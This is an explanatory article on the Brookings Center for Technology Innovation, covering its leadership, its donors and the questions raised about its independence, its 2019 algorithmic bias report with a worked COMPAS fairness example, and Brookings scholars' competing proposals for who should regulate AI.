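# The Brookings Center for Technology Innovation and its work on AI regulation and equity

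## What the center is, who runs it and who funds it

The Brookings Institution is a private, nonprofit think tank in Washington that opened in 1916. Its scholars study public policy and try to get their findings to policymakers. It has five research programs: Economic Studies, Global Economy and Development, Foreign Policy, Brookings Metro (which covers cities and regions) and Governance Studies. Governance Studies, which covers how American political institutions work, houses the Center for Technology Innovation (CTI). Brookings says the center's job is to produce research that affects debate and policymaking on technology, and to brief policymakers. Brookings spent $105.2 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, including $14.1 million on Governance Studies, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), which gives no separate figure for CTI.

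Other parts of Brookings also publish on AI, and outsiders easily confuse them with the center. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative (AIET) works across the institution, and Brookings credits it with leading the adoption of a shared vision for its AI policy work. AIET's director, Elham Tabassi, came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, where she wrote a widely used framework for managing AI risk. An earlier director, Chris Meserole, left to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Economic Studies, the largest program by spending at $22.5 million, has its own scholars who write about AI. Foreign Policy scholars cover the military side of AI. Their long dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which the center had no part, contributed to the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China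 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Brookings' *Research independence and integrity policies* state that the conclusions in every publication are solely those of its authors and that the institution takes no positions. A headline that begins "Brookings says" therefore nearly always refers to the views of one or two named people, and their colleagues may disagree.

### From broadband to AI

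Brookings founded the Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) in 2010, with Darrell West as founding director. West, a political scientist, had joined Brookings in July 2008 as vice president and director of Governance Studies. Before that, he taught at Brown University for more than 20 years, directed its Taubman Center for Public Policy from 2000 to 2008, and wrote a prize-winning book on how public agencies use digital technology.

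The center's early agenda was about getting people and agencies online, and its web page still lists those topics: broadband investment, cloud computing, mobile communications, telemedicine, electronic textbooks and the efficiency of government technology. The list has no separate entry for AI, although the page can't be very old, since it names the current director. West's book titles show a similar focus, from *Digital Medicine* (2009) through *Digital Schools* (2012) to *Going Mobile* (2015), before he turned to robots, AI and automation in *The Future of Work* (2018). IndustryWeek's biography, *Darrell M. West*, lists that book but gives his current research as educational technology, health information technology and mobile technology. Also in 2018, West and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, published a report on AI policy. They expanded on the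 subject in a 2020 book, *Turning Point*.

Nicol Turner Lee took over as director on July 1, 2020, according to West's notice on the Brookings site. A sociologist, she joined Brookings in 2016 and led the center's report on algorithmic bias in 2019. Her earlier work was on unequal access to the internet. At the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, she developed the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later cited in its National Broadband Plan. In 2023 she launched the AI Equity Lab, a project on nondiscriminatory AI.

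West kept the vice presidency of Governance Studies at the handover but has since given it up. Brookings' page *Darrell M. West* now lists him as a senior fellow in the center, with research interests in AI, robotics and the future of work.

### How the center works

The center publishes most often on TechTank, a blog of short commentary that West and Turner Lee co-edit. Turner Lee also co-hosts a podcast of the same name, which is still running. In Brookings' *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026), an episode from November, she talks with Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, about who should pay for AI that serves everyone.

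The center publishes its longer work as reports and books, and it convenes groups of experts. West and Elaine Kamarck, a Brookings colleague who specializes in government reform, wrote *Lies That Kill* (2024), a citizen's guide to disinformation. West also surveys public opinion on AI, and he previously directed the opinion laboratory at Brown's Taubman Center. Authors at the center have written about deepfakes (fabricated but realistic video or audio), copyright, and Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

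Much of the center's effort goes into reaching officials directly. Turner Lee testified at a House hearing in September 2025. She sat on the technology advisory committee of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, and co-led its first report on AI and risk management. In July 2024 the FCC proposed that radio and television stations, and similar outlets it regulates, disclose when the political ads they carry contain AI-generated content. Its notice cited West's short article on AI in the 2024 elections for the point that AI-generated ads allow precise targeting of voters. The citation shows that officials found the article useful, but not that it changed the proposed rule.

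### Donors and disclosures

Brookings publishes the names of its donors and the range each donation falls in. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon at $500,000 to $999,999, Meta at $250,000 to $499,999, and Microsoft and the chip designer Qualcomm at $100,000 to $249,999 each. Salesforce, Netflix, T-Mobile and the chipmaker TSMC each gave between $50,000 and $99,999. OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google are not listed.

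Google was only briefly absent from the donor lists. A list that Brookings (2026) prepared under House of Representatives rules for July to December 2025 puts Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, in the $500,000 to $999,999 range. Amazon is again in the same range.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together gave Brookings between $0.85 million and $1.75 million in fiscal 2025, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the $78.2 million it recorded in contributions, grants and contracts. Their share of CTI's funding might be quite different, but Brookings doesn't publish the breakdown needed to calculate it.

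Articles that discuss a donor carry a notice. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), in which Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, attack the Trump administration's AI plan, has one. It identifies Google, Amazon and Meta as "general, unrestricted donors to the Brookings Institution" and states that the findings are the authors' own and "not influenced by any donation." Unrestricted gifts are not tied to a particular project or publication. Most money at Brookings does come with donor restrictions, which applied to $52.7 million of that $78.2 million.

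A company that pays for a named project has an obvious say in what gets studied. A general gift isn't tied to a particular paper, but it still leaves the institution hoping the donor will renew it the next year. The notice also doesn't give amounts, so readers have to check the annual list to learn whether a donor gave $5,000 or $900,000.

### The dispute over independence

Critics have questioned Brookings' funding for over a decade, mostly over its influence on the choice of topics. The Washington Post's *At fast-growing Brookings, donors may have an impact on research agenda* (2014) examined eleven years of donor lists. It found that corporations made up 25 percent of donors giving at least $50,000 in 2013, up from 7 percent in 2003, while the share from abroad rose from 6 to 22 percent. Brookings disputed the method because a gift received in one year may fund several years of work, and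 it offered expense figures that showed only modest growth. Its officials added that no single donor supplied more than 2.5 percent of the budget.

The Post's most instructive case concerned marijuana rather than technology. Peter Lewis, an insurance billionaire who wanted to legalize the drug, sent a lawyer to Brookings in November 2012 and later gave $500,000. Brookings had co-hosted one seminar on legalization before that visit; from early 2013 its scholars produced at least 20 seminars, papers or op-eds on the subject. One contributor, Stuart Taylor Jr., said he felt no pressure. He also said he probably wouldn't have taken on the work if he had been a militant opponent of legalization, because donors can't be expected to fund what they would deplore. Tom Loveless, an education scholar, had criticized a policy that a major donor backed and had never had his independence compromised, but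 he thought the new reliance on donors limited the topics of research "considerably."

In August 2016, the New York Times drew on thousands of pages of internal documents to accuse Brookings of pushing donors' agendas and sharing draft studies with them. Brookings' president replied point by point in *New York Times Allegations and Response* (Talbott, 2016), calling the coverage tendentious and saying that scholars, never donors, have the last word on what they publish. He conceded the worst example, a 2014 memorandum with Lennar, a home builder that was redeveloping a San Francisco shipyard. The memorandum gave the impression that Brookings would publicly validate the project in return for money. Talbott called the language inappropriate and said that Brookings should also have disclosed the funding at events where its scholars appeared with Lennar executives. Brookings had tightened its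 conflict-of-interest rules in 2015, before the reporters showed it the documents.

Brookings also receives money from large technology companies. *Facebook, Google Donate Heavily to Privacy Advocacy Groups* (Stoller, 2019) examined seven nonprofits for Bloomberg Law while Congress was debating a privacy bill. In fiscal 2018 Brookings had received $250,000 to $499,999 from Google and $100,000 to $249,999 from Facebook, and a Brookings privacy event that July included speakers from a Facebook and Google trade group and from an advocacy group that both companies fund. A Brookings spokesperson said the institution refuses gifts from donors who seek to predetermine its recommendations. *FT: Big Tech increases funding to US foreign policy think-tanks* (Protothema, 2022) summarized a Financial Times count of the largest technology companies' giving to four Washington think tanks, including Brookings.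 The total rose from at least $625,000 in 2017–18 to at least $1.2 million in 2019–20. Amazon and Google.org gave Brookings alone at least $1 million in the second half of 2025.

Brookings's most public embarrassment over foreign money involved Qatar, which had pledged it $21.6 million between 2011 and 2014, largely for a center in Doha. In June 2022, Michigan Public (2022) reported on court filings in which the FBI said that Allen had made false statements and withheld documents about his role in an illegal lobbying campaign for Qatar. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (2022), he was accused of using a Brookings email account for the work. He resigned within days, and a spokesperson said he had done so "to ensure Brookings can continue to pursue its mission without distraction." The next month, Senator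 Elizabeth Warren's office announced a letter asking what Brookings had done to prevent such conduct (*Warren Calls for Answers from Brookings Institution*, 2022).

The inquiry ended without charges, and no court tested the FBI's allegations. Allen's lawyer said in January 2023 that the Justice Department had closed the inquiry, and a law enforcement official confirmed this anonymously in a story published by Courthouse News. The fiscal 2025 donor list does not include Qatar's government. Sweden's foreign ministry gave at least $500,000, and Norway's foreign ministry and Taiwan's representative office in Washington gave at least $250,000 each.

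Current Brookings policy bars staff from lobbying, from work that would require registration as a foreign agent, and from promoting any donor's interests. Scholars keep final authority over their methods and conclusions. Under Brookings' *Donor guidelines*, corporations and governments cannot give anonymously, and Brookings must acknowledge a funder in any report or event it made possible. These rules deal well with a donor who wants to edit a conclusion, but they do much less about the problem Taylor described, in which an author who might have disagreed never starts the work.

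A scholar's conclusion that suits a donor is weak evidence of influence, because donors look for people who already agree with them. Written records are much stronger evidence, such as a donor's changes to a draft or a promise of favorable attention in a gift agreement, which is roughly what the Lennar memorandum contained. Timing, as in the marijuana case, falls somewhere between the two in strength.

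No documentary evidence of donor influence has surfaced about CTI. The Post and Bloomberg Law investigations do not name the center, and the Times allegations that Talbott quotes mainly concern the program now called Brookings Metro. Allen wrote with West on AI, but the inquiry into him was about Qatar. The Bloomberg Law report comes closest to the center's field, but it shows who was on a panel, not that anyone changed a finding. The November podcast is similar, since the McGovern Foundation gave Brookings between $500,000 and $999,999 in fiscal 2025. Wheeler and Baer's article suggests independence from donors, since they accuse three by name of fighting regulation to make their own rules and call for a federal agency to oversee them.

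One hostile article doesn't rule out that donors may have a quieter effect on which subjects the center's authors take up. Google was on the donor list in fiscal 2018, off it in fiscal 2025 and back within six months. Comparing what the center's authors wrote about Google in those periods, and how often, would be better evidence than the critics' suspicions or Brookings' assurances.

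## The 2019 report on algorithmic bias and the equity work that followed

The center's work on AI and discrimination builds on *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, a Brookings report from May 2019. Nicol Turner Lee wrote it with Paul Resnick, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, and Genie Barton, who headed an institute on marketplace trust at the Better Business Bureau. They drew on two roundtables with a total of 40 participants, including themselves, university computer scientists, civil society groups and staff from companies such as Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Uber. The recommendations were the authors' own, not a consensus of the participants.

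The report is about software whose inferences about people affect who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. It calls a decision biased when its outcomes are "systematically less favorable" to members of a group and no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can discriminate through its effects. The Supreme Court accepted that idea in 1971, in a case about an employer whose test and diploma requirements favored white applicants and had no connection to the jobs. The definition is difficult to apply because people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about which differences between groups are relevant.

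### Where bias comes from

The 2019 report stresses two causes of algorithmic bias, one of which is historical prejudice that survives in the data. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and the software learned to mark down any résumé that contained the word "women's." Engineers removed the terms they had spotted but couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't find other ways to rank men higher, and Amazon dropped it.

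The other cause is data that represent some groups poorly. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, tested three commercial systems that infer a person's sex from a photograph. They made almost no mistakes on white men, but one misclassified darker-skinned women more than 20 percent of the time, and the other two did so about 34 percent of the time. Too much data on a group can also harm its members. Police mug-shot databases hold a disproportionate number of Black Americans, so a face search is more likely to match one of them falsely.

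Hiding race and sex from a model often fails to prevent bias because other information can stand in for them. Amazon once chose which zip codes would get same-day delivery based on the number of Prime members there, the distance to a warehouse and the number of people willing to deliver. Although race was not one of these factors, the selection excluded poor, mostly Black neighborhoods. Similarly, a job-matching tool that isn't given applicants' sex may still score two otherwise identical résumés differently because one applicant is named Mary and the other Mark.

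Hiding a defendant's sex from a bail tool can even create bias. In many places women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A tool that has to give both the same score overstates the woman's risk, and a judge who relies on it may hold her while releasing a man who is no less dangerous.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and judges use it in bail decisions. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that Black and white defendants with the same high score reoffended at almost the same rate.

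Both claims can be true at once. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in group B do. The tool flags 70 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 70 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged as high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 35 | 14 |
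| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 15 | 6 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 15 of 50 (30%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |

Northpointe's test finds this tool fair, since a flag is right 70 percent of the time in both groups. By ProPublica's test it is unfair, since a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag. The gap follows from a formula:

share wrongly flagged = share of reoffenders caught × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders)

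The first two terms are the same for both groups and multiply to 0.3. The last term is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the full product is 30 percent for group A and 7.5 percent for group B.

Closing the gap requires giving up something else. If the tool also had to wrongly flag no more than 7.5 percent of group A, with its flags still right 70 percent of the time, it could catch only about 9 of the 50 reoffenders. Alternatively, it could wrongly flag 30 percent of group B while still catching 14 reoffenders there, but then only 14 of the 38 people it flagged would reoffend, so a flag would be a less reliable sign of reoffending in group B than in group A. The conflict disappears only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool never makes a mistake. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist who took part in the roundtables, had proved a general version of this result with two colleagues.

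"Algorithmic Bias Detection and Mitigation" concluded that fairness is a human judgment and that someone has to decide which error rates to equalize in which situations. It did not say which error rate should take priority in bail decisions, so it gives courts little help in choosing a tool. A deeper problem is that reoffending is usually measured by new arrests. If the police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, part of the difference between groups reflects policing, and neither ProPublica's measure nor Northpointe's corrects for that.

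### The remedies

Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton wanted Congress to clarify how civil rights law applies online, since the main statutes on employment, housing and credit date from 1964 to 1974. They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products for a limited time under lighter rules and active supervision. Arizona and the United Kingdom already ran sandboxes for financial technology. The third proposal to Congress was a safe harbor, which would shield companies from liability for using sensitive data to find and correct bias.

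The safe harbor is the best of the three ideas because it addresses the problem that hiding race creates. A lender can't check whether its model treats Black borrowers worse without knowing, or at least estimating, who is Black. Collecting that information may breach privacy rules or give plaintiffs evidence. The sandbox is harder to defend in this field. Lighter rules make sense when customers notice a failure and complain, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved.

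The 2019 report recommended that companies and agencies conduct regular audits, preferably by outsiders. It gave the example of a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county commissioned independent reviews, which found racial differences in error rates, and it released a rebuilt version in November 2018. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), Turner Lee used the same tool as a warning, citing news reports that it had flagged a disproportionate number of Black families for mandatory neglect investigations and that social workers disagreed with its scores a third of the time. Those findings covered the tool's first years, so they don't show that the rebuild failed, but they do show that a county can use a flawed tool on families well before an audit corrects it.

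The report's most original proposal was the bias impact statement, a list of questions that the operator of an algorithm answers about its purpose, data, testing and affected groups. A company that wants software to rank résumés for sales jobs, for example, would write down what the tool decides and whom it affects. It would then examine the training data, and might find that most past hires were men. In that case, it would name women as a group at risk, run identical résumés under men's and women's names, and choose in advance how large a gap in rankings it would tolerate.

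Suppose the tool then recommends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, well below the 80 percent that federal agencies have used for decades as a warning line in hiring. The company would have to decide whether to retrain the tool, add human review or abandon it. The template sets no threshold, so a company could choose 50 percent, and the tool would pass.

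### Does a voluntary statement work?

The authors described the statement as self-regulation, and a company that skips it or fills it in badly faces no penalty. They suggested public recognition as an incentive. A month later, in *Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2019), Turner Lee suggested a "gold seal of approval" for companies that follow good practice. New York University's AI Now Institute had designed a stricter assessment for government agencies, with outside review, notice to affected people, a comment period and a way to challenge decisions. The 2019 Brookings authors thought it required too little forethought before a system's launch. Their version starts earlier but lets the company decide whether to publish it or seek outside review.

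The 2019 report proposes the bias impact statement as a complement to civil rights law. If that law clearly covers algorithms, a company whose algorithm causes a disparate impact can lose in court, and writing a statement before launch is an inexpensive way to reduce that risk. The statement also creates a record that a judge could examine, but this approach only works if somebody is likely to sue.

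The guest list gives reason to suspect industry influence. At least 14 of the 40 participants worked for companies, four of them for Facebook, and nobody came from the NAACP or the other older civil rights organizations. The report discloses that five technology companies gave Brookings unrestricted support and that Resnick was a consultant to Facebook. None of this shows that companies softened the text, and the report's first recommendation was for stronger law. Still, a template that companies helped discuss was unlikely to burden them much.

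Turner Lee has since moved toward the critics. In Brookings' *Police surveillance and facial recognition* (2022), she and her colleague Caitlin Chin argued that voluntary moratoriums, such as the promises by Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to stop selling facial recognition to the police, were insufficient because police departments could buy from someone else. They also noted that Amazon had kept its software out of a federal accuracy test while still licensing it to law enforcement. By 2025 Turner Lee was asking for "proper enforcement mechanisms" and independent agencies with the money and staff to use them.

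### Hiring, privacy and police cameras

Other Brookings scholars took up parts of the 2019 agenda. Alex Engler, then a fellow at Brookings, examined audits in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021). He warned that a vendor can pay for a narrow audit and then advertise it as proof that its product is fair, so audits are worth little unless they are independent and follow agreed standards. In *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* (2021), he studied software that predicts how much scholarship money will persuade each applicant to enroll. Colleges use it to fill places while spending less on aid, and Engler argued that this probably leaves some students with more debt and a lower chance of graduating. Better training data wouldn't prevent that harm, because it comes from using the software as intended.

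Cameron Kerry, a former general counsel of the Commerce Department and a visiting fellow at the center, worked on privacy law, which can help or hinder bias testing. The 2019 report had raised the concern that strict limits on personal data would stop companies from checking their own models. *Bridging the gaps* (2020), by Kerry, Turner Lee and two colleagues, proposed a federal privacy law with civil rights protections. A bipartisan House bill in 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, offered a workable compromise by barring discriminatory uses of personal data while letting companies use such data to test themselves for discrimination. The bill never reached a floor vote.

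The work on facial recognition looked most closely at how government uses the technology. Turner Lee and Chin cited congressional auditors, who found that about half of the 42 federal agencies with law enforcement officers were using it in 2021. Clearview AI, a private supplier, had collected roughly 10 billion images, compared with about 640 million in the FBI's databases. False matches had led to the arrests of at least three innocent Black men. A federal study of 189 programs found that those developed in the United States made more errors on Black, Asian and Native American faces than on white ones.

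Turner Lee and Chin thought that even a perfectly accurate system would leave unequal outcomes in place if police used it mostly in the neighborhoods they already watch most closely. They also pointed out that agencies can buy people's location histories from data brokers without the warrant they would often need to get the same data from a phone company. Their main remedy was therefore a stronger federal privacy law. Elsewhere at Brookings, the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative addressed similar issues in *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition*, part of a series on AI and bias.

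Turner Lee's book *Digitally Invisible* (2024) returns to her earlier subject, people without good internet access. The link to algorithmic bias is fairly direct, because people who are rarely online produce less data, and models tend to predict less accurately for groups with less data.

### The AI Equity Lab

The AI Equity Lab, which Turner Lee started in 2023, adopted the 2019 report's framework. The lab's slides from that December (Brookings, 2023) repeat the report's account of how bias enters at the design, training and results stages. Brookings planned a research platform, workshops on eight areas from criminal justice to voting rights, and a "Hidden Figures Repository" to help journalists and officials find under-represented AI experts.

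Brookings has since published research that tests the lab's concerns. In April 2025, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington described experiments in which language models screened résumés with varied names, much as the Mary and Mark example suggests. The models favored white-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in 11 percent. In September 2024, Chiraag Bains had argued that disparate impact would be the key legal doctrine for preventing AI discrimination.

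Chinasa Okolo, a computer scientist, led the lab's work on the Global South. She argued in 2023 that countries there needed a larger role in global AI governance. Her 2024 paper on Africa treated data protection as a foundation for regulating AI. As with the bias impact statement, the weakness is enforcement. Many African governments have data laws, but some lack the staff and money to enforce them.

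### What policymakers did with it

On March 6, 2019, Turner Lee asked a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee to modernize civil rights law and announced the coming report (*Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, 2019). On June 26, she presented the report's remedies, including the bias impact statement and safe harbors, to the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI.

In July 2022 she addressed a House Homeland Security subcommittee about facial recognition at the border, in *Mitigating bias and equity in use of facial recognition technology* (2022). She asked Customs and Border Protection for clear notice and a chance to opt out, software that works equally well for all groups, better training for officers, and civil rights safeguards. In her full written statement she also asked Congress to let foreign travelers see and correct their records, since the government could keep their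 photographs for 75 years but deleted those of citizens within 12 hours. She made clear that she was not asking for a ban. Customs and Border Protection did not take part in the hearing, according to AAAE's *Pekoske Nomination for Second TSA Term Advances*, a bulletin for airport executives.

Her position had hardened slightly by March 2024, when she spoke to the US Commission on Civil Rights. In *Creating equitable standards for federal use of facial recognition technology* (2024), she said the government should either adopt proper safeguards or consider not using the technology. She also wanted compensation or a right of appeal for people it harms. She had just served on a National Academies committee on facial recognition, which the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security sponsored.

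On September 17, 2025, Turner Lee asked a House Oversight subcommittee for human oversight of automated decisions, disclosure, audits and adequate funding for consumer agencies. She told the subcommittee that the country still relied largely on existing statutes, six years after she first asked Congress to update civil rights law. Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025) led with her plea to leave room for state protections. The official record, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), shows that Representative Brown later sent her further questions. These invitations show that lawmakers wanted to hear from her, but not that they acted on her advice.

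Documented use of this work by others is modest. Jinyan Zang, a roundtable participant whom the authors thanked for his input, published a Brookings paper in 2021 on racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook. The Lawyers' Committee (2023), a civil rights organization, cited Zang's paper, not the 2019 report, as evidence of discriminatory ad targeting in written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

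The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House issued in October 2022, resembles the 2019 report. The White House defined algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts, warned about proxies, and called for testing before and after launch. It also made an exception for using demographic data in bias testing, much as the report's proposed safe harbor would. It went further where the bias impact statement was weak, asking for independent evaluation and for public impact assessments wherever possible.

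The one personal link is Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who attended the roundtables and later helped write the Blueprint at the White House. But AI Now and many academics had made similar proposals by 2022, and although both documents use Amazon's hiring tool as an example, the Blueprint cites a Reuters article for it. The 2019 report may have contributed to the Blueprint, but the similarities alone can't establish that it did.

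The Blueprint was guidance without legal force and is now an archived web page. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, seven months after Bains had called the doctrine essential. Turner Lee told Congress that the administration had also cut more than $1 billion in research funding and ended grants that supported diverse early-career scientists. She also said that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had lost funding. The bureau had earlier warned lenders that using a complicated model did not excuse them from explaining a credit denial.

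An executive order can't repeal the civil rights statutes, so private plaintiffs and states can still bring cases. But companies have less reason to look for disparate impact when the federal government is unlikely to pursue it, which removes much of the pressure on them to write voluntary bias impact statements. Some of that pressure now comes from states. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over automated underwriting that had allegedly disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen borrowers.

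## Who should regulate AI: the proposals and the federal response

Turner Lee's requests to Congress did not specify who should enforce new AI rules. Brookings authors have made proposals ranging from an advisory committee to a new federal agency. They disagree about whether the agencies that already regulate banks, employers and hospitals can also oversee the software those organizations use.

### Broad principles and an advisory committee

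In the earliest and least demanding proposal, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018), West and Allen advised governments to set broad objectives for AI rather than regulate individual algorithms. They thought that trying to open the "black boxes" would slow innovation, and warned that Europe's limits on data collection would deny self-driving cars the detailed maps they need. They also wanted existing discrimination law extended to digital platforms.

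West and Allen didn't explain who would decide whether a company had met a broad objective. A rule that lenders must treat applicants fairly has little effect until somebody checks a model's results. They left the next steps to a federal advisory committee, which a bill then before Congress would have required the secretary of commerce to create. The bill gave the committee 540 days to report, but West and Allen wanted 180. West (2018) addressed Congress's Joint Economic Committee in *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth* the day after his report with Allen appeared.

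That bill died, but a law enacted in January 2021 created a National AI Advisory Committee. West and Allen had endorsed an idea already in a bill, so its adoption is weak evidence of their influence. The committee published its first report in 2023, more than two years after the law passed. The White House had set up a panel in May 2018, weeks after West and Allen's report, but its members were government officials, according to GeekWire.

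### New powers for existing agencies

Alex Engler thought that algorithms for hiring, lending, college admissions and medical care were too different for one regulator to handle. In his 2023 Brookings paper, *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, he proposed giving two powers to the agencies that already cover those fields. The first is the administrative subpoena, which would let an agency order a company to provide testimony, documents, data, code and models. The second is the power to write binding rules for a whole category of algorithms, such as those that rank résumés.

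To use the second power, an agency would have to show that the category meets three conditions. It must put people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services at risk. It must affect either a large number of US residents (Engler suggests perhaps 500,000) or more than 25 percent of a specific group, such as one occupation. And it must influence decisions that the agency already regulates. The agency could then choose from eight kinds of rule, including disclosure, accuracy standards, correction of wrong data and a human alternative.

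An agency with subpoena power wouldn't have to depend on the voluntary audits that the 2019 report recommended. Engler's *The AI regulatory toolbox*, published by Brookings, describes problems that audits had uncovered, including discrimination, inaccuracy and misuse of data, some of which may break existing law.

Engler opposed a central regulator for these decisions because people and software make them together. If one agency supervised the loan officer and another the software, they would constantly dispute whose case it was. He did think a new agency was worth considering for data privacy and online platforms. He also admitted that rewriting each civil rights and consumer law for algorithms would be better than his plan, but he doubted that Congress could do it.

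### Wheeler's digital agency

Tom Wheeler, a visiting fellow at Brookings, has argued for a new agency since 2020. He once ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries, and he chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017. Under him, the commission barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, but it repealed that rule after he left.

Wheeler's time at the FCC made him skeptical of licenses. The agency oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, he wrote in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). Broadcasters originally accepted duties of fairness and diversity along with their licenses, then gradually got those duties weakened or removed while keeping the licenses. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed licenses for powerful AI models in 2023, Wheeler replied that licenses would protect the companies already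 in the lead and wouldn't stop people from using free, open models, much as the FCC never eliminated pirate radio. Microsoft was a Brookings donor at the time, so Wheeler was opposing a donor's stated position.

Wheeler prefers standards for a product's effects. For example, the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet FCC limits on radio interference, but its maker could choose the design.

Tom Wheeler's *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Brookings, 2023) names three problems he thinks a regulator must solve: AI changes faster than agencies write rules, its risks vary widely, and companies make the rules when government doesn't. Existing agencies can pursue old crimes that AI makes easier, such as phone scams that use a voice cloned from three seconds of audio. AI also worsens market concentration, misinformation and the loss of privacy, all of which Congress failed to address on digital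 platforms. For harms nobody has foreseen, Wheeler would rely on a duty of care, the old legal principle that a provider must look for the dangers in its product and reduce them.

Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020) first proposed the agency in a Harvard paper, *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions*. It would have three commissioners with staggered five-year terms, no more than two from one party. Besides the duty of care, the paper proposed a duty to deal, which obliges a company that controls an essential service to offer it to everyone on fair terms. A "Code Council" of industry and public representatives would draft codes of conduct, and the agency would enforce the codes it approved. The agency could also act alone if the council's work was inadequate.

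### The argument from 1996

In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler based his case on the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Telephone, cable and broadcasting had been separate markets until digital technology let one network carry all three services. Congress allowed companies to enter each other's markets and told the FCC to stop the owners of bottlenecks, such as the lines into customers' homes, from blocking rivals.

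Wheeler sees similar bottlenecks in AI, which he describes as layers of chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that sells both cloud computing and its own AI application could charge a rival application more for computing, or refuse to serve it. He expects competition to reduce profits on models, so their owners will try to use them to dominate the applications built on them. The agency he proposes would first guarantee fair access to computing, models and distribution, subject to national security and safety. It would then oversee safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

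The 1996 law is an awkward model. Wheeler concedes that "scale won" because much of the old AT&T monopoly recombined and local cable operators merged into a few national companies. He concludes that regulators must stay vigilant. Lawrence Spiwak, who heads the Phoenix Center, a research group that generally favors lighter regulation, drew a less favorable lesson in *A Poor Case for a "Digital Platform Agency"* (2021). He argued that rules forcing companies to share their networks won't last if regulators misjudge the economics. He also noted that courts have mostly rejected the broad duty to deal that Wheeler presents as settled common law.

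Wheeler also says the second step is impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system without access to it. But access for auditors is different from access for competitors. Under Engler's plan, an agency could use a subpoena to examine a model even if its owner refused to sell to rivals.

### MacCarthy's regulator and the industry alternative

Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident senior fellow at the center, would start with particular industries. *Regulating Digital Industries* (MacCarthy, 2023) proposed a regulator for search, social media, online commerce, mobile apps and advertising technology. It would handle competition, privacy and content moderation together because a gain in one can damage another. For example, making it easy to move between platforms helps competition but may help people who spread hatred avoid moderators. Just Security's *Book Review* pointed out that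 this regulator could inspect the AI a social network uses but would not oversee AI developers as an industry, a large difference from Wheeler's proposal.

MacCarthy would assign regulation first to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law, and later to a new agency. At the 2023 launch of his Brookings book, *Regulating Digital Industries*, he recalled that Congress first gave authority over telephone rates to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which did not use it for 20 years, and later created the Federal Communications Commission. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman, wanted to leave regulation with the FTC. MacCarthy said he could accept that if it worked.

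His position on AI developers has since changed. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) propose requiring a license for every frontier model, the most capable kind of general-purpose model. Approved outside auditors would test each model against federal standards, and an audit would count as accepted if the government didn't act on it within a set time. This deadline limits delay but doesn't answer Wheeler's objection that licenses favor companies rich enough to get them.

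Another option is an industry body under federal supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokers, inspects them and can expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules. A similar body sets reliability standards for the electric grid. Wheeler cites both as precedents, but the agency he proposes would have more power than the grid's federal regulator, which can return a standard but can't rewrite it.

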